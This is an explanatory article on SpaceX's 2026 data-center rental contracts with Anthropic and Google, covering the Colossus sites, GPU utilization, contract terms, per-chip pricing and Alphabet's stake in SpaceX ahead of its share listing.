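# SpaceX's Data-Center Rental Revenue from Anthropic and Google and Its 2026 Stock Market Listing

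## SpaceX's businesses and data centers before May 2026

In May and June 2026 SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk founded in 2002, agreed to rent AI computing capacity to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for $1.25 billion a month and to Google for $920 million a month. Together the fees total $2.17 billion a month, or about $26 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's entire 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. SpaceX listed its shares on the stock market on June 12, 2026.

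On May 20, 2026, SpaceX published its prospectus (Form S-1), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. The filing gave the industry and the public their first real look at the company's finances, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX's IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company's Financials* (2026).

### Three segments, one of them profitable

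SpaceX reports its business in three segments. The Space segment launches rockets for customers and develops new rockets. The Connectivity segment is Starlink, the satellite internet service. The AI segment includes the Grok family of AI models, the social network X (formerly Twitter) and the data centers. The figures below come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the June 1 revision of the prospectus.

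| Segment | 2025 revenue ($ billion) | Share of total | Operating profit or loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 4.09 | 22% | −0.66 |
| Connectivity | 11.39 | 61% | +4.42 |
| AI | 3.20 | 17% | −6.36 |
| *of which advertising* | *1.84* | *10%* | |
| *of which "AI solutions and infrastructure"* | *1.36* | *7%* | |
| Total | 18.67 | 100% | −2.59 |

(Rounding accounts for small differences in the sums.)

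Starlink made all of the profit. The investor Tunguz calculated that its operating income was 39% of its revenue. The Space segment lost money because SpaceX charged it $3.0 billion for research on Starship, its next rocket. Without Starship, the segment would have earned about $2.3 billion. It also records no revenue for launching Starlink satellites, which was the purpose of 122 of the 165 Falcon flights in 2025.

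The AI segment lost almost two dollars for every dollar of revenue. After interest and taxes, the company as a whole had a net loss of $4.9 billion.

Advertising on X brought in more than half of the AI segment's revenue. The other line, "AI solutions and infrastructure", did not include data-center rental in 2025, despite its name. SpaceX lists under it subscriptions to X and Grok, licenses to use X's data, and fees from developers who connect their own software to Grok. Together these brought in $1.36 billion for the year, less than one month of the combined Anthropic and Google fees at the full rate.

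The segment was not growing fast before the contracts. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $818 million, up 12.5% from a year earlier. Subscription revenue rose by $177 million, but advertising revenue fell by $100 million while X rebuilt its advertising system.

SpaceX already depended heavily on one customer before Anthropic began renting its data centers. In 2025, a buyer that SpaceX calls Customer A supplied 20.9% of revenue, and no other customer supplied more than 10%.

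### How the AI figures got into the 2025 accounts

SpaceX owned none of the AI business until February 2, 2026, when it acquired xAI, including X, and paid in shares. Musk had bought X, then called Twitter, in October 2022. His AI company, xAI, began work in March 2023 and took over X in March 2025.

Because Musk controlled all of the companies involved in the deal, accounting rules treat it as a reorganization within one owner's holdings. SpaceX therefore rewrote its past accounts as though the companies had been together all along. A buyer normally counts an acquired company's revenue only from the day of the purchase.

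SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses alone had revenue of $15.5 billion in 2025 and an operating profit of about $3.8 billion. Including xAI and X raises revenue to $18.7 billion and turns the profit into an operating loss of $2.6 billion. Both versions are correct, but the $18.7 billion describes the company that investors bought into in June 2026, while the $15.5 billion is closer to what SpaceX sold as it existed in 2025.

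### Colossus 1 and Colossus 2

xAI built its data centers to train and run Grok. What such a building supplies is compute, meaning processing capacity for training and running AI models. Most of the work falls to GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that carry out huge numbers of calculations side by side. Those at issue here are all Nvidia's: the older H100 and H200, and the newer and much faster GB200 and GB300. Because electricity is so often the scarce ingredient, the industry tends to state the size of a data center in megawatts rather than in floor space or number of machines.

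Colossus 1 is in Memphis, Tennessee, inside the shell of an old factory. SpaceX reports that xAI had the first cluster of about 100,000 H100s running in 122 days, drawing about 130 megawatts. It compares this with an industry benchmark of roughly two years for a 100-megawatt site. The build was very quick, though the comparison somewhat favors xAI because the benchmark is for construction on empty land and xAI started with a building.

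The site then grew to roughly 300 megawatts and more than 220,000 GPUs, a mix of H100, H200 and GB200, according to the AI news site TensorFeed. TensorFeed is a weak source for such an important number, but the power figure is consistent with SpaceX's own. In its original May prospectus, SpaceX reported 0.3 gigawatts (300 megawatts) of installed chips at the end of 2024, before work on the second site began.

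Colossus 2 is a group of buildings in Memphis and in Southaven, just over the state line in Mississippi. SpaceX describes its growth in three steps:

- a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s, drawing 210 megawatts, which xAI brought online in 91 days
- a second of 110,000 GB300s, drawing 220 megawatts, in 64 days
- a further expansion of at least 220,000 GB300s and more than 400 megawatts, still under way when SpaceX filed

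The research group Epoch AI independently tracks the site using satellite and drone images, and estimates its power from the visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the start of land clearing to February 2025 and matches the first cluster to images from October, nearly eight months later. SpaceX's 91 days must therefore start well after land clearing began. SpaceX's and Epoch AI's accounts agree closely on the size of the site, which Epoch AI puts at about 490 megawatts in April 2026 and 946 megawatts in mid-June, after the expansion. By then the site had the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s.

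SpaceX gives the combined capacity of both sites as about 1.0 gigawatt at the end of March 2026, but the 300 megawatts at Colossus 1 and 430 megawatts at the first two clusters of Colossus 2 add up to only 730. The way SpaceX counts may explain the gap. Its measure, "nameplate compute draw", multiplies the number of GPUs installed by the power each would use, whether or not they are switched on, so the figure could already include chips for the next expansion. The measure leaves out cooling and lighting, and it gives little indication of how much of the hardware was in use.

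To build this quickly, xAI had to generate its own electricity. It brought both sites online almost entirely on generators it had installed, with large Tesla batteries to smooth the supply. For Colossus 2, it put natural gas turbines on the Mississippi side of the border. Epoch AI suggests this may have been because approval would come faster there.

### What the building cost

The AI segment's capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips) rose from $0.5 billion in 2023 to $5.6 billion in 2024 and $12.7 billion in 2025. The 2025 total was 61% of everything SpaceX invested that year and four times the segment's revenue. In the first quarter of 2026, the segment spent another $7.7 billion.

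SpaceX could not have kept up that pace from its own earnings. Its cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in those three months, and its debt was $29.1 billion, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

The segment's $6.4 billion operating loss for 2025 does not include the $12.7 billion of capital expenditure, though some commentary on the prospectus confused the two. ABI Research's *SpaceX's IPO*, for instance, attributed the loss mainly to heavy capital expenditure. When a company buys a server, it spreads the price over the years it expects to use the machine and records each year's share as an expense, called depreciation. SpaceX assumes five to six years for servers and 20 to 25 for the data center infrastructure around them. Buying $6 billion of servers with a six-year life would therefore lower profit by $1 billion a year, though the cash would all be spent in the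 first year.

Depreciation contributed to the 2025 loss, as did salaries, legal bills and payments to other firms for cloud computing. Excluding depreciation, share-based pay and restructuring charges, the segment still lost $1.2 billion. Larger depreciation charges were still to come because much of the equipment was new. SpaceX's servers and networking gear had cost it $22.7 billion by the end of 2025, up from $6.9 billion a year earlier.

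Depreciation matters for the rental contracts because it continues even when a chip sits idle. An owner with spare GPUs bears nearly their full cost whether or not it rents them out, so almost any rent improves its financial results.

### How renting compute works

When a customer rents compute, the chips stay in the owner's building, and the customer runs its own software on them over a network connection. The owner provides the power and cooling and replaces parts that break.

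Companies that rent out chips commonly charge in one of two ways. The first is by the hour, with no commitment. CoreWeave, which mainly rents out Nvidia GPUs, lists a set of four GB200s at $42 an hour, or about $10.50 per GPU-hour according to *SpaceX*, robonomics' analysis of the share filing. The second is to charge a fixed fee for a large block of chips reserved for months or years, which the customer pays whether or not it uses them. SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic and Google are of this second type. SpaceX calls them cloud services agreements in its filings, but "rental contract" is a fair description.

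A firm like CoreWeave makes money by renting out GPUs. At $10.50 an hour, a GPU brings in about $92,000 a year if it is rented all the time, or $46,000 if it is rented half the time. The owner's costs are nearly the same in both cases, because most of the money went into the chip and the building before the first customer arrived, and interest on any loans is due regardless. Profit therefore depends on keeping the machines rented and on still getting a good price for them when newer chips come out. This makes long reservations attractive to owners, even at a lower hourly price, though they give less protection if the customer can easily leave.

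CoreWeave buys chips to rent them out, but xAI bought its chips for Grok, so SpaceX's own models cannot use a GPU while it is rented to someone else.

Recognized revenue is what a company enters in its accounts for service it has already delivered. A run rate, or annualized revenue, takes the revenue from one month or quarter and scales it up to a year. If a customer starts paying $100 million a month on December 1, the company has recognized $100 million by the end of the year, but it can also quote a run rate of $1.2 billion. The run rate is a projection that holds only if the customer stays and the fee does not change.

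Annualized revenue is usually close to actual yearly revenue for a steady business, but the two can differ enormously for a new contract. SpaceX's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.69 billion, which annualizes to $18.8 billion, about the same as its 2025 revenue. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure* annualized Anthropic's monthly fee to $15 billion and reported that this nearly matches the combined 2025 revenue of the Space and Connectivity segments. The arithmetic is right, but it compares twelve months of fees that SpaceX had yet to earn with actual 2025 sales.

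SpaceX had agreed to supply compute to one outside company before Anthropic. In April 2026 it signed a deal to provide GPU capacity to Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes AI tools for programmers, and to work with it on AI models. Unlike an ordinary rental, the deal also gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares, and SpaceX would owe Cursor $10 billion in fees if it ended that option. By then xAI was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, and SpaceX had unused compute elsewhere.

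## May 2026: Anthropic rents the Colossus data centers

On May 6, 2026, SpaceX and Anthropic announced that Anthropic would rent all of Colossus 1. Some accounts say the deal was signed on May 3, but SpaceX's prospectus gives only the month. Musk had met senior Anthropic leaders only the week before, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic expected to have the site's full capacity, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs, within the month. In *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), SpaceX's AI unit, by then called SpaceXAI, gave the same number and mix of chips as TensorFeed, which makes those figures much more credible.

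The companies did not disclose the contract's price or length, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) noted that evening. They did say that Anthropic had "expressed interest" in working with SpaceX on several gigawatts of computing capacity in orbit, which does not commit Anthropic to anything. An endorsement from a leading AI company was still useful to SpaceX, which planned to spend some of the money from its share sale on data centers in space.

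### Why Anthropic wanted it

Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. Its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. To keep its servers from overloading, it limited how much each subscriber could use Claude in any five-hour period and tightened the limits at busy times of day. Ji reports that its core products were still available only about 99.1% of the time. That works out to almost 80 hours of downtime a year, while the industry's target allows about five minutes.

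The shortage affected developers most. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) linked the shortage to the strict limits and to a shift toward charging customers by usage.

Anthropic relaxed its limits on the day of the announcement:

- It doubled the five-hour allowance for Claude Code, its programming tool, on its paid plans.
- It ended the peak-hour reductions in Claude Code for individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans.
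- It raised the limits for developers who build its Opus models into their own software.

Anthropic credited these changes to the SpaceX contract and its other recent compute deals. It planned to use Colossus 1 to serve Pro and Max subscribers, so the site would be mainly for inference (running a finished model to answer users) rather than for training new models.

Those other deals were much bigger. Anthropic had an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts and another with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for 5 gigawatts. It had also arranged $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud and a $50 billion investment in American data centers with Fluidstack. Colossus 1 adds about 3% to the 10 gigawatts in the first two agreements. But Amazon was to supply nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026, and the Google and Broadcom capacity would only begin to arrive in 2027, while SpaceX had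 a finished building with the chips already in it. Anthropic was turning away paying customers in May, so it had good reason to pay for capacity that was ready, even if it expected far more a year later.

### A deal between rivals

The announcement surprised people because Grok and Claude compete and Musk had been hostile to Anthropic. Earlier in the year he had called its AI "misanthropic and evil". He now wrote on X that he had spent time with the company's team and that "no one set off my evil detector".

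Ji quotes Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, calling the deal "a blow to the idea that Grok will remain a frontier model", meaning one of the most capable in the world. Mollick argued that a company trying to stay at the frontier does not give up capacity for training or inference. Musk answered that he was comfortable leasing out Colossus 1 because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2.

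That answer was reasonable on May 6, but it became weaker two weeks later, when Anthropic began to rent part of Colossus 2 as well. SpaceX was still training Grok 5 there, so it had not given up on developing its own models, but it was now renting some of its newer chips to a competitor.

### Why SpaceX had chips to spare

Musk said that his company did not need all of its computing capacity, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Axios that Colossus 1 had ended up with capacity that "Grok's user base never grew into". The company had moved training to Colossus 2, which left the older site free for inference.

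A third explanation, from the South Korean investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, is that Colossus 1's mixture of chips is bad for training but acceptable for inference. The bank's report, on which Tom's Hardware based *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, estimated that Colossus 1 held roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. xAI had built the site so fast that it installed whatever Nvidia could deliver.

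The reason lies in how thousands of chips train one model together. In simplified form, they repeat a cycle:

1. Each GPU, or small group of GPUs, takes a different portion of the training data and calculates how the model's internal numbers should change.
2. The GPUs combine their results, so that every copy of the model receives the same update.
3. Once the update is complete, they all start on the next portion.

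No chip can start the third step until the slowest chip has finished the first. A GB200 does this kind of arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. If both get the same amount of work and the H100 takes ten seconds, the GB200 finishes in four and then waits for six. Adding more GB200s does not shorten the cycle. Engineers call this the straggler effect. They can reduce it by giving faster chips more work, but this complicates the software, and they cannot always divide a model in the same way across chips with different amounts of memory.

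Inference involves much less waiting. The operator loads a complete copy of the trained model onto each small group of GPUs, and each group answers requests independently. When a group of GB200s finishes early, the system sends it the next request without waiting for the slower H100s. A site with three kinds of chips can therefore run near its full potential as long as each group contains only one kind.

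This reasoning is sound, but it seems to explain only a small part of xAI's difficulties. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, and it does arithmetic at the same speed. The roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s among the site's 220,000 chips could therefore keep pace with each other fairly well. If each GB200 counts as 2.5 H100s, the site had the computing power of about 250,000 H100s. Slowing every GB200 to the pace of an H100 would reduce this to 220,000, a loss of 12%. xAI could have avoided most of that loss by leaving the GB200s out of its largest training runs and using them for other work.

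The story is also weakly sourced. In *SpaceX Locks Google Into A $920 Million-Per-Month Compute Deal After Anthropic*, the technology writer Saleem repeats it but attributes it to "anecdotal chatter". Musk's only stated reason was the move to Colossus 2.

### What the 11% figure means

Much of the coverage mentioned the mixed chips alongside xAI's reported utilization of just 11%. Tom's Hardware took that figure to mean that 89% of the computing power at Colossus 1 was going to waste.

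The number comes from an internal xAI memo that Business Insider first reported. *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, an article in The Information, also reports it, citing a person who had seen the data. The number covers all of xAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs, more than half of which must have been outside Colossus 1, so it cannot show the effect of the mix of chips at that site.

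It also measures efficiency rather than how many chips were free, so a data center can score 11% with every chip in use. The measure, called model FLOPs utilization, compares the useful arithmetic that goes into a model with the most that the chips could do in theory. No company gets close to 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that most of xAI's competitors had trouble getting above 40%, and called 11% "appallingly low". On those numbers, xAI was getting roughly a quarter as much useful work out of each chip as a well-run competitor.

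The Information's own explanation was that training tends to come in bursts. Researchers run a large job, then study the results before deciding what to do next, and the chips are used less in the meantime. Inference is steadier. This is another reason, independent of the mix of chips, why the same building could be worth more to Anthropic than to xAI.

SpaceX gave investors a different account, stating in its prospectus that it had "sufficient capacity" for both its own models and its obligations to Anthropic. This is compatible with the reports of low use and with Rolfes's view that Grok had too few users, but it describes only SpaceX's needs at the time. Whether the capacity is sufficient also depends on how efficiently SpaceX uses the chips it keeps. At 11% efficiency, it would need nearly four times as many chips as a company at 40% to do the same training work, so the low efficiency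 is as much a reason to keep more chips as a sign that SpaceX could spare them.

### The price and the second site

SpaceX published the price in the prospectus it filed on May 20, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the passage. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX was still handing over capacity. Either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the figures to WIRED, but neither company disclosed the reduced fee.

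At the full rate, Anthropic would pay $3.75 billion a quarter, more than the $3.2 billion in revenue that SpaceX's AI segment had in all of 2025. WIRED cited a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic expected more than $10 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so the full fee would be over a third of that.

By the day of the filing, the contract covered more than Colossus 1. Tom Brown, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its computing capacity, wrote on X that day that the company was expanding the partnership and would be "scaling up on GB200 capacity in Colossus 2 throughout June", as quoted in HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026). Verdict also reports that the 300 megawatts at Colossus 1 came first and the second site followed.

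This explains why accounts of the deal give two numbers of chips. The 220,000 figure covers only Colossus 1. In the amended prospectus of June 1, SpaceX added that the agreements covered about 325,000 GPUs across both sites, along with ordinary processors, storage and networking. The difference of about 105,000 GPUs is very close to the roughly 110,000 GB200s in the first cluster at Colossus 2, and Brown said Anthropic was getting GB200s. Anthropic had probably rented all or nearly all of that cluster, which left SpaceX with the GB300s for Grok 5, but this is an inference because SpaceX gave only the combined total.

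Confusing the two numbers makes the rent per GPU look much higher than it was. Saleem, for example, compared the $1.25 billion monthly fee with 220,000 GPUs, which overstates the price of each by nearly half.

Even for 325,000 GPUs, SpaceX obtained far more than outsiders had expected. Before the price was public, Mirae Asset used typical hourly rents to estimate that Colossus 1 could bring in $5 billion to $6 billion a year. Scaling this up to 325,000 GPUs gives about $7 billion to $9 billion, compared with an actual fee of $15 billion. Part of the gap arises because the additional chips were newer and would command a higher rent, but an immediate supply of this size was also clearly scarce.

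Under the contract, Anthropic would run its models on a competitor's machines. SpaceX stated that Anthropic would keep ownership of its content, models and data.

Musk wrote on X that SpaceX was "in discussions with other companies to do the same", and the company said in its prospectus that it expected to sign more such contracts. It signed one with Google within weeks.

### Three years or 180 days

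News reports multiplied the monthly fee by the length of the contract. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the most widely repeated total, nearly $45 billion, or about 36 months at $1.25 billion. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, put the value between $43.75 billion and $46.25 billion, depending on how one counts the first two months. Bloomberg also mentioned the notice clause, but much less prominently than the $45 billion.

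On May 28, eight days after the filing, Musk denied that SpaceX had made a three-year commitment. He wrote that the company "has not committed to leasing Colossus for years", though he thought the arrangement could last that long. He said SpaceX had agreed to a 180-day lease, with either side able to cancel on 90 days' notice after that. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," he wrote. He promised not to leave Anthropic "hanging", but said that SpaceX might need the capacity back if compute became very scarce.

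Rajan (2026) pointed out in the Reuters report on the post, *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six-month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*, that SpaceX had not mentioned a six-month lease in its filing. SpaceX had disclosed the 90-day notice clause to investors but no minimum period. SpaceX filed its amended prospectus on June 1, four days after Musk's post and three days after the SEC's staff had asked about the contract. The amended version said that either party could give 90 days' notice only "after the initial three-month period".

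| Description of the contract | Terms | Earliest possible end |
|---|---|---|
| Prospectus, May 20 | 90 days' notice, with no minimum period stated | August 2026 |
| Musk's post, May 28 | 180 days, with 90 days' notice "thereafter" | Early November 2026, or about the end of January 2027 |
| Amended prospectus, June 1 | Three months, then 90 days' notice | Early November 2026 |

Musk's wording is ambiguous about the earliest date the contract could end. If the 90-day notice could only be given after the 180 days, the contract would last at least 270 days. If the 180 days included the notice period, his description matches the amended prospectus almost exactly, since three months plus 90 days is about 180 days. The second reading is more likely because it makes his post consistent with the company's filing.

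Under the June terms, Anthropic could have given notice in early August and left in early November. It would have paid $5 billion in full fees for July through October, plus the reduced fees for May and June and the fees for a few days in November. Anthropic was therefore committed to paying roughly a ninth of the $45 billion in the headlines, and the rest depended on both companies wanting to continue.

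If the deal had ended early, Anthropic would have struggled to replace 325,000 GPUs in 2026, when most of its other large deals had yet to deliver. SpaceX would have lost $1.25 billion a month by taking back chips it did not need for Grok. But both companies' circumstances could change quickly, so the termination clause was useful to each of them. Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*, that SpaceX could reclaim its chips if it suddenly needed them for Grok, and its customers could leave if they found cheaper capacity elsewhere.

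SpaceX supported Musk's account that it wanted the short term, although the owner of an expensive data center would not usually prefer a tenant who can leave. In its June 1 reply to the SEC, SpaceX called the flexibility "a reason why the Company negotiated for a termination provision", according to Cape Fear Advisors. "This is a short-term deal," Musk wrote the same day in a post quoted by Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. He added that it might be renewed at a lower, equal or higher price, or it might end. By October the companies had amended the terms, and Anthropic was paying for much more capacity.

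## June 2026: Google rents 110,000 chips

On June 5, 2026, a week before its shares began trading, SpaceX signed a second large rental contract, this time with Google, and told investors the same day in a supplement to its prospectus. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029. In return it would get "approximately 110,000 NVIDIA GPUs, CPUs, memory, and other related components", according to the filing text in Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026). Google would pay a reduced fee, which SpaceX did not disclose, through the end of September while SpaceX was still handing over capacity.

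The full rate applies for 33 months and totals $30.4 billion, the figure rounded in the title of Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). As in the Anthropic deal, Google keeps ownership of its content, models and data, and either company can end the contract long before 2029.

### The conditions

Babu (2026), in *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO*, set out the terms for Reuters on the day of the filing. In order of date, they are:

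1. SpaceX had to give Google access to all of the GPUs by September 30, 2026, which was 117 days after the signing.
2. If SpaceX missed that date, it had a grace period of one month.
3. If it was still short after that, Google could cancel immediately, or keep the GPUs it had received and pay proportionally less. With 88,000 GPUs, for example, the fee would fall by a fifth to $736 million.
4. After December 31, 2026, either company could end the contract by giving 90 days' notice.

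Google could therefore give notice at the start of January 2027 and leave at the start of April. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that Google would by then have paid six months of full fees, or about $5.5 billion. That is 18% of the $30.4 billion, and Google would owe it only if SpaceX delivered the chips. Anthropic's firm commitment was an even smaller share of its headline total.

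Tom's Hardware's *Google signs $920M monthly compute deal with SpaceX* (2026) puts both the delivery deadline and the December date in 2027, a year too late. Cape Fear Advisors, working from the filing, gives 2026 for both. The 2027 dates also conflict with the fee schedule, because Google would have paid the full fee for a year before SpaceX had to finish delivering. Babu's report, which Tom's Hardware used, gives the two dates without a year, which may have caused the error. A December 2027 date would have committed Google to 18 months of full fees, or $16.6 billion, three times the real minimum.

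### Why Google rented from a competitor

Google was an unlikely customer because its Gemini models compete with Grok and it designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). By some estimates it owns more AI computing power than any other company, according to The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute* (2026). It had also agreed to supply Anthropic with capacity from 2027.

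A Google Cloud spokesperson told CNBC and The New York Times that the contract was "a short-term, timely agreement" that would give Google "bridge capacity" for Gemini Enterprise, according to Engadget's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month* (2026). The spokesperson said demand for the product had been higher than Google expected. Gemini Enterprise, which Google launched in October 2025, is a subscription that large businesses use to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps.

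Google had the money to build data centers. In April it raised its 2026 capital expenditure forecast to $180–190 billion, according to Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute* (2026), and it expected to spend significantly more in 2027. Its parent company, Alphabet, was also selling new shares to help pay for this, worth $80 billion according to The Next Web and $85 billion according to Techzine. A year of rent to SpaceX, at $11 billion, is about 6% of the 2026 forecast.

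Google lacked capacity that it could use within months. A data center needs a building and a power supply before its first chip can run, and SpaceX's benchmark for a new 100-megawatt site is about two years. At the power per chip that SpaceX reports for Colossus 2, 110,000 GPUs need roughly 220 megawatts. If Google underestimated demand when it planned its 2026 data centers, it could not correct this in 2026 by spending more on construction.

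The Next Web saw the contract as an unusually public admission that demand had outgrown Google's supply. This is probably right, although companies also benefit from presenting a shortage as proof that their product is popular. The spokesperson did not explain why Google wanted Nvidia chips when it has its own. The simplest explanation is that SpaceX's data centers contain Nvidia chips, and Google needed a building with power as much as it needed chips.

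"Short-term" is a fair description of the contract because Google can leave in April 2027, even though the term runs to 2029. If Google meant what it said, it planned to stop renting once its own data centers caught up, and SpaceX should not have counted on the full $30 billion. Demand may keep growing faster than Google can build, however. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Musk said in late November that Google wanted more of SpaceX's compute.

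Under the contract, a second competitor would be using chips that could have gone to Grok. Musk had said in March that Grok needed to be rebuilt, and he had earlier suggested that Colossus 2 would be for the company's own work. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that its strategy gave it "substantial flexibility" in how it used and made money from its capacity.

### The price per chip

Google pays more than twice as much per GPU as Anthropic. The hourly prices below assume an average month of 730 hours.

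| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| GPUs | about 325,000 | about 110,000 |
| Price per GPU per month | $3,850 | $8,360 |
| Price per GPU per hour | $5.30 | $11.50 |

Both fees also cover processors, memory and other equipment, so these figures are the price of a GPU with everything it needs to run.

Uncertainty about the number of chips does not explain the price difference. Techopedia quotes an analyst named Sigel, who used the earlier count of about 220,000 GPUs for Anthropic and found the price extremely high by past cloud computing standards. Even on that count, Anthropic would pay $7.80 an hour per GPU, about a third less than Google.

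Contract length does not explain the price difference either. The two contracts end within a month of each other in 2029. Google's minimum commitment covers more months at the full fee than Anthropic's, and customers who commit for longer usually pay less per hour.

Timing is a slightly better explanation. Anthropic received most of its chips immediately, while Google had to wait until autumn for its full allocation, and immediate delivery should cost more in a shortage. SpaceX was also about to sell shares and had good reason to want another famous customer quickly, which would have strengthened Google's bargaining position. But SpaceX signed the contracts about a month apart, and by June it knew that Anthropic had accepted a high price.

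The most important difference is probably the age of the chips. SpaceX did not disclose which model Google would get, or at which site. But Anthropic had already rented all of Colossus 1 and, it seems, the GB200 cluster at Colossus 2. That left the GB300s, the newest Nvidia chips at either site, and the additional GB300s SpaceX was still installing. By contrast, robonomics and Mirae Asset both estimate that about 200,000 of Anthropic's 325,000 chips were older H100s and H200s.

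There are two rough ways to correct for this. The first is to compare the price of computing power instead of the price of a chip. The GB200 and GB300 each do the arithmetic for training about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so Anthropic's chips are equal to about 512,000 H100s and Google's to about 275,000. Anthropic pays $3.30 an hour per H100 equivalent, and Google pays $4.60. Google's price is 37% higher by this measure, compared with 117% higher per chip. The difference may be smaller for Google's purposes, because the GB300 has more memory than the GB200 and is faster at the low-precision arithmetic common in inference.

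The second way is to split Anthropic's fee between the two sites. Mirae Asset's estimate for Colossus 1 at typical rents is about $420 million to $500 million a month. Subtracting this from the $1.25 billion fee leaves $750 million to $830 million for roughly 105,000 GB200s at Colossus 2, or $9.80 to $10.90 per chip per hour. Google's $11.50 is 5% to 17% higher. The split is hypothetical, because Anthropic pays a single fee, but it suggests the two companies were paying similar prices for similar chips.

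Both prices are also close to the public market rate. In mid-2026, CoreWeave's list price for a GB200 with no commitment was about $10.50 an hour, so Google agreed to pay 9% more for what was probably a newer chip. This is still a good price for SpaceX, because a customer that reserves 110,000 GPUs would normally expect a large discount from the list price, and Google does not appear to have received one.

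One reason may be that very few sellers could offer so many chips in one place. A large block of GPUs on a fast internal network can run jobs that the same number of chips scattered among small sites could not. In late November, Musk posted that deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). This is weak evidence because Musk was selling tightly connected clusters, and it describes the market almost six months after Google signed.

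### Alphabet's stake in SpaceX

Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owned part of SpaceX. It invested $900 million in 2015 and was by far the largest institutional shareholder after the June share sale, according to Reuters' *Alphabet's SpaceX bet grows to $94b* (2026).

Sources disagree about the size of Google's stake in SpaceX. Bloomberg's *Alphabet Poised for $100 Billion Windfall on SpaceX Investment* (2026) reported that Google held 6.11% at the end of 2025, citing a filing in Alaska, where companies must name any holder of 5% or more. Tolomia (2026) still gave "roughly 6%" in Quartz in July, but the correct figure by then was about 4.2%. Alphabet held 551.2 million shares at the end of June, according to Entrepreneur India's *Alphabet’s SpaceX Investment Grows Hits USD 94 Bn* (2026), and SpaceX expected to have about 13.1 billion shares after the offering. SpaceX had issued many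 new shares in February to buy xAI, which reduced every earlier investor's percentage.

The stake was worth $94.2 billion at the June 30 share price of $170.86. By August 13 the price had fallen to $141.29 and the stake's value to $77.9 billion, a drop of about $16 billion, which is more than Google would pay SpaceX in a year.

Donald Harrison, who runs partnerships and corporate development at Google, has been on SpaceX's board since February 2015. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated June 3, the board judged him to be an independent director after considering his employer's business with SpaceX. It noted that the payments in each of the last three financial years had not exceeded the greater of $200,000 or 5% of either company's revenue.

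SpaceX signed the Google contract two days later. Five percent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue is about $930 million, or about one month of Google's fee. The payments due in the last three months of 2026 total $2.76 billion, which would exceed 5% of SpaceX's revenue for the year unless that revenue passed $55 billion. The board's statement was about past years and was not wrong when SpaceX published it, but it was a poor guide to SpaceX's future relationship with Google. The practical effect on SpaceX's governance was small. Musk would control about 82% of the votes after the offering, so stock exchange rules did not require a majority of independent directors, and SpaceX did not plan to put Harrison on its audit committee.

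Alphabet's stake in SpaceX gave Google a possible second motive for the deal. At the offering price of $135 a share, the stake was worth $74.4 billion. If the contract raised SpaceX's share price by 7.4%, Alphabet would gain $5.5 billion on paper, as much as the minimum Google had to pay. A shareholder in that position might overpay for compute, or rent more than it needed, to help the offering succeed.

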